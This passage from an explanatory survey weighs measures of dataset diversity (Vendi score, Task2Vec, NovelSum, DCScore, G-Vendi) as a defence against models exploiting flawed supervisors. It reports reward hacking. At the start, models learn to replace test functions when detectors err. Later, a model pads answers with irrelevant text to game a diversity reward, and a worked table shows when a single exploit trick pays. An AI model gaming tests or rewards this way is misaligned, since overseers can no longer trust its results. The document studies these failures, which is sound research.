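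Both remedies relied on a perfect detector, which could run the full set of correct tests. When the researchers made the detector wrong 10 per cent of the time, penalties left an average cheating rate of 15 per cent, and one of the three runs learned the exploit. A detector that read the model's internal activity was right only about 80 per cent of the time, but there was no cheating after training with it. The kind of mistake a detector makes may therefore matter more than how many it makes. The experiments did not test broader data as a remedy, but they suggest that it would need to include problems on which replacing the test function earns no reward.

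## How diversity is measured

A developer who wants to broaden a dataset needs a way to tell whether one dataset is more diverse than another. Most of the experiments described so far did not measure diversity. Tiapkin and colleagues, for example, changed the number of prompts and assumed that variety changed with it. Researchers have proposed more than twenty numerical measures, and some predict fairly well how a model will perform after training. But the studies behind them did not test whether training on higher-scoring data makes a model less likely to exploit its supervisor, and there is reason to doubt that any score computed from the training data alone could predict this.

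### Counts, words and distances

The simplest measure, the number of distinct prompts, treats two wordings of one question as just as different as a chemistry problem and a request for a poem. Measures of word overlap do a little better. Distinct-n, for instance, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a dataset by the total number of sequences, so repeated phrases lower the score. But "the film was dull" and "that movie bored me" share no words, so distinct-n counts them as entirely different.

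Most newer measures start from embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Texts with similar meanings should have points that lie close together. The usual score is the average distance between all pairs of points. A few methods use a language model instead, either to judge diversity directly or, as *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes, to tag each instruction so that a developer can count the tags.

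Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 embedding-based measures and found that names were used inconsistently. "Remote-Clique", for example, means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their average in another. To compare the measures, they separated diversity into variety (how many categories the data covers), balance (how evenly it covers them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They built datasets of 10,000 items, some made of simulated points and others of texts on Wikipedia topics. They varied one component at a time, in five steps, and checked whether each score moved in the right direction. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three components. Graph Entropy, which links the points into a network and summarises its structure, did best overall.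 Disparity was the hardest component to detect.

*emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software tool for these measures, began with 1,000 lines of news and added other kinds of text while keeping the total constant. Average distance rose at every step. But each added source was also more varied internally than the last, so the test can't separate the effect of having more sources from the effect of having more varied ones.

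### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed an idea from ecology. A forest with ten equally common species has a diversity of 10, and a forest with only one species has a diversity of 1. The Vendi score likewise gives the effective number of different items in a dataset. The user chooses a similarity function, which equals 1 for identical items and 0 for items with nothing in common. The similarities between all n items form a matrix, K. The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each is the share of the dataset that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

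Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Suppose a developer can collect only ten responses. Two responses to the same prompt have a similarity of 0.8, and responses to different prompts have a similarity of 0. If the developer uses ten prompts and collects one response to each, every eigenvalue is 0.1 and the score is 10.

A prompt with m responses contributes one eigenvalue of (1 + 0.8(m − 1))/10 and m − 1 eigenvalues of 0.02. Five prompts with two responses each therefore give five eigenvalues of 0.18 and five of 0.02, for an entropy of 1.935 and a score of about 6.9. Two prompts with five responses each give two eigenvalues of 0.42 and eight of 0.02, for an entropy of 1.355 and a score of about 3.9. So two responses to one prompt count as 1.38 different items, and five count as only 1.94.

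These scores depend heavily on the similarity function.

| Similarity within a prompt | Similarity between prompts | Ten prompts, one response | Five prompts, two responses | Two prompts, five responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

In the second row, the similarity function compares only the prompts, so extra responses don't raise the score. In the last row, all the prompts are somewhat alike, as a set of news articles might be, so having more of them helps less. A different function could even reverse the ranking. If similarity depended only on the method used to solve a problem, ten problems all solved by the same method would score 1, while two problems with five solutions each, all by different methods, would score 10.

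In large datasets, the Vendi score is more sensitive to added topics than average distance is. If all items on a topic count as identical and different topics have nothing in common, going from 50 equally common topics to 100 doubles the Vendi score but raises the average distance only from 0.98 to 0.99. But copying an entire dataset leaves the Vendi score unchanged, so a fixed set of responses has the same score whether training uses it once or 50 times, even though repetition made a large difference in the distillation experiments.

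*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting that changes how much common and rare items count. The highest setting is the most sensitive to duplicates. It makes the score the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue, which gives 5.6 for the five prompts above and 2.4 for the two. Low settings are more sensitive to rare items, which may make them more useful when a few unusual responses cause most of the harm.

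### Scores that use a model's training

Some measures are based on how a model would learn from the data. Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced one of these, the Task2Vec diversity coefficient, in *Beyond Scale*. They draw batches of text from a dataset and fine-tune the last layer of GPT-2, a small language model, on each batch. They then estimate how much each of the model's weights matters for predicting that text. These estimates form the batch's Task2Vec embedding, and the diversity coefficient is the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of batches.

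The diversity coefficient depends on how the batches are made. For a mixture of five sources, it was 0.217 when each batch contained text from all five, but 0.294 when each batch came from a single source. Mixing sources within each batch makes the batches more alike, which lowers the coefficient even though the dataset is just as varied.

*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-Vendi, which applies the Vendi formula to gradients, the directions in which individual examples would change a model's weights. If two examples have similar gradients, learning from one should also help with the other, so a set with many different gradients should teach more. Jung and colleagues compute the gradients with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, compress each one to 1,024 numbers and scale them all to the same length. Two questions about different subjects can have similar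 gradients if their solutions follow the same steps.

NovelSum and DCScore are both computed from embeddings. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) defines NovelSum as the sum of each example's novelty. An example is more novel the farther it lies from the others, with the nearest neighbour counting most, the second nearest half as much, and so on. The method also stretches distances in crowded regions, because a model can learn different things from two mathematics or code problems that look alike. It measures crowding in the larger pool from which the developer is choosing, so the score depends on that pool as well as on the dataset.

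DCScore, from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, treats each item as its own category and estimates the probability of assigning it to itself:

DCScore = Σᵢ [exp(Kᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ)].

An item with many close neighbours has a low probability. The setting τ controls how sharply the score distinguishes similar items. With τ = 0.1, the three sets in the first row of the Vendi table would score 10.0, 8.8 and 6.5, but with τ = 1 they would score 2.3, 2.1 and 1.6. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the value of τ.

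### What the validation studies tested

The main studies checked their measures against quite different outcomes.

| Measure | Outcome | Datasets | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task2Vec diversity coefficient | Prediction loss on web text | 3 | R² of about 0.8 |
| NovelSum | GPT-4's ratings of chat responses | 53 for LLaMA, 25 for Qwen | 0.97 and 0.90 |
| G-Vendi | Accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks | 300 | 0.90 in mathematics, 0.89 in logical inference |
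| DCScore | Temperature used to generate the text | 21 for each setup | 0.98 to nearly 1 |

Miranda and colleagues trained 44 models of 51 million to 7 billion parameters, and argue that diversity caused the better performance. But their training sets covered only three levels of diversity: 0.158 for patents, 0.168 for medical abstracts and 0.195 for a mixture of the two. A line fitted to three points can easily have a high R². Models trained on the mixture may have done better on web text simply because the mixture resembled web text more than either source did.

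Yang and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared 53 datasets of equal size. Each contained 10,000 instructions with responses, and they trained LLaMA-3-8B separately on each one. NovelSum's correlation of 0.97 with performance is the average of two standard coefficients, and the Vendi score reached 0.78 on the same datasets. Random samples of their main pool had a combined performance score of 1.20, compared with 0.07 for samples of Alpaca and −0.14 for samples of Dolly, two other instruction datasets. These collections probably differ in quality as well as diversity. NovelSum ranked selections from the main pool almost correctly, but the differences among them were much smaller. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, so the performance scores themselves came from an imperfect supervisor.

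Zhu and colleagues tested DCScore by correlating it with the text generator's temperature setting. Raising the temperature makes a language model choose less probable words more often, which usually increases variety. Plain distinct-n also had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with temperature, so the test was too easy to show an advantage for the newer measure. DCScore's agreement with human rankings was lower, between 0.79 and 0.90. They measured performance after training only in a small experiment with three temperatures.

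Jung and colleagues came closest to measuring performance against a true target. A fallible teacher, a 72-billion-parameter model, wrote the problems and solutions used to train smaller models, which were then tested on benchmarks with their own correct answers. But the experiment recorded only the smaller models' final accuracy, not how closely they agreed with the teacher or whether their accuracy had peaked and then fallen. A model trained on diverse data may have learned more mathematics without becoming any less likely to copy the teacher's mistakes.

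*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) is more closely related to safety. It trained detectors of undesirable behaviour, such as sycophancy, on 112 versions of synthetic data. Adding a measure of word diversity to the usual quality checks helped predict how well the detectors worked, but the correlations were at most 0.49. The study measured the accuracy of a detector, not whether a model learned to exploit one. To test the defence directly, an experimenter would train copies of one model against the same flawed supervisor, on datasets with different diversity scores, and see which copies' gold metrics fell.

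### Claims of diversity without measurement

Some researchers doubt that performance after training should be used to validate a diversity measure. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. The creators explicitly justified the need for diverse data in only 52.9 per cent of cases, and many did not define diversity. Some also assumed that a larger dataset must be more diverse.

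Zhao and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from the social sciences, which often measure things that nobody can observe directly. A dataset's creators should first say which property they mean, such as the country where each photograph was taken, and choose an observable indicator of it. They should then check that the indicator agrees with other measures of the same property and does not correlate with measures of unrelated properties. If diversity means a range of question types, for instance, the score should not depend on the gender of the people in the pictures.

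Creators of 48.5 per cent of the datasets supported their claims by testing how well a model performed. Zhao and colleagues object that performance can improve because the model has learned a shortcut. Su and colleagues agree that a correlation with performance doesn't prove that a score measures diversity, since the score may reflect something else that improves performance. Yang and colleagues disagree, arguing that performance directly reflects diversity once an experiment has minimised other influences.

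Each side has a point, because measures of diversity have two different uses. Someone describing a dataset's contents needs a measure that matches the stated property, even if no model benefits. A developer looking for a defence needs to know how the data affects a model, but has to measure the right outcome. The objection about shortcuts is especially serious when the same flawed supervisor both trains the model and scores the result.

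Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, support the call for measurement but note that Zhao and colleagues mostly discuss how to build datasets. They ask researchers to say whether a score measures the number of categories or the balance between them. Adding data cannot reduce the number of categories, but it can make an imbalance worse. They add that similarity scores measure how much the items in a dataset resemble one another, but not what is missing from it. A developer deciding what to collect next may find it more useful to know what is missing.

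### Embeddings, size, quality and difficulty

Embedding-based measures may reflect the wrong kind of diversity. Jung and colleagues generated one set of mathematics problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 fictional characters, so it contained many kinds of reasoning in a narrow range of settings. They generated a second set from 100 example problems and 10,000 characters. Training on 10,000 problems from the first set led to a score of 54.8 on unfamiliar tests, against 38.2 for the second, on a scale where 100 would match a model trained on the full pool. The first set also had a higher G-Vendi score (63.2 against 51.9), but its embedding-based Vendi score was lower (22.0 against 24.5), presumably because the second set's many characters varied its topics and wording.

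Changing the model that produces the representation can also change the result. Facility Location, a measure of how well a dataset represents a larger pool, had a correlation of 0.77 with performance in Yang and colleagues' LLaMA experiments but only 0.08 in their Qwen experiments. Both the embeddings and the trained model were different, so the embeddings may not explain the drop. G-Vendi was more stable, but its correlation with performance fell from 0.90 to 0.77 when the gradients came from a base model without instruction training. Zhao and colleagues advise testing a dataset in several embedding spaces, which would at least show whether a ranking depends on one of them.

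A Vendi score can never exceed the number of items, so scores for samples of 1,000 and 100,000 are not directly comparable. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) examines how the score changes with sample size. It also notes that the bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, controls how sensitive the score is to clusters. Jung and colleagues avoided the size problem by comparing subsets of equal size. When they compared subsets of different sizes, training on 10,000 diverse examples often led to better performance on unfamiliar tests than training on 100,000 less diverse ones, though size mattered more on familiar kinds of problem.

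Quality is harder to control for. The Task2Vec coefficient is highest for random tokens, at about 0.40, while ordinary training datasets score between 0.15 and 0.25. In Zhu and colleagues' small training experiment, a classifier reached 89.1 per cent accuracy when trained on a dataset generated without examples, which had a DCScore of 482, but only 73.4 per cent when trained on one generated from a few examples, which had a DCScore of 2,048. Within each generation method, higher diversity went with higher accuracy, but the difference between methods was much larger.

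Jung and colleagues kept the quality of their datasets similar by generating all the data with one process, but they didn't fully separate diversity from difficulty. Average perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, had a correlation with performance of −0.63 in mathematics and 0.60 in logical inference. Perplexity is only a rough guide to difficulty, but datasets with different diversity scores may also have differed in how hard they were to learn.

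A diversity score can itself be over-optimised. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model rewarded for diverse responses and correct final answers to school mathematics problems learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text. Counting diversity only to the extent that a response resembled the question did not help, because the model added superficially related text. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tries to prevent this by crediting diversity only in responses that pass a quality check. Developers who choose data by its diversity score face a similar risk, since the highest-scoring examples may be the strangest rather than the most useful.

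### Variety in the supervisor's mistakes

The defence also needs the supervisor's mistakes to vary between subjects, which even a perfect measure of textual variety would not capture. If the supervisor makes the same mistake on every subject, one trick can exploit it everywhere, however varied the prompts are. A single trick earns much less reward when the mistakes differ from one subject to another.

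Suppose a dataset has ten subjects with 100 prompts each. The supervisor accepts 80% of honest answers, all answers that use a trick suited to its flaw in that subject, and 20% of answers that use the wrong trick.

| Supervisor's flaws | Honest answers accepted | One trick used everywhere | The right trick for each subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in all ten subjects | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
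| Different in each subject | 800 | 280 | 1,000 |

The prompts are identical in both rows, so any measure of their variety gives the same result. Honest answers get more reward than a single trick only in the second row. A model that learns all ten tricks, and when to use each, still gets the most reward. But that strategy is harder to learn, and Burns and colleagues' student models did better when a labeller's errors were harder to imitate.

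A developer can't tell from the training data which row applies. Suppose a supervisor gives long essays higher scores. It may be right that longer essays are better, or readers may prefer the shorter ones, in which case the supervisor has a flaw that a model could exploit on every prompt. The essays and scores are the same in both cases, so any calculation based on them, including one that uses gradients, gives the same result. G-Vendi depends on the responses a teacher wrote, but not on whether they are correct.

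Detecting the difference requires information from outside the dataset, such as a more reliable judge's labels for a sample of it. The Vendi score could then measure how varied the supervisor's mistakes are, because it accepts any suitable similarity function. If similarity were 1 for two examples of the same mistake and 0 otherwise, a sample of mistakes from the first row of the table would score 1. A sample with equal numbers of mistakes from each subject in the second row would score 10. Nobody appears to have tested such a score. Interpreting it would also require knowing the supervisor's overall accuracy, because varied mistakes offer little protection if the supervisor rarely rewards honest answers.

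Comparing several ordinary supervisors would be cheaper but would miss any mistakes they share. Either way, the developer would need new samples as training changed the model's responses.
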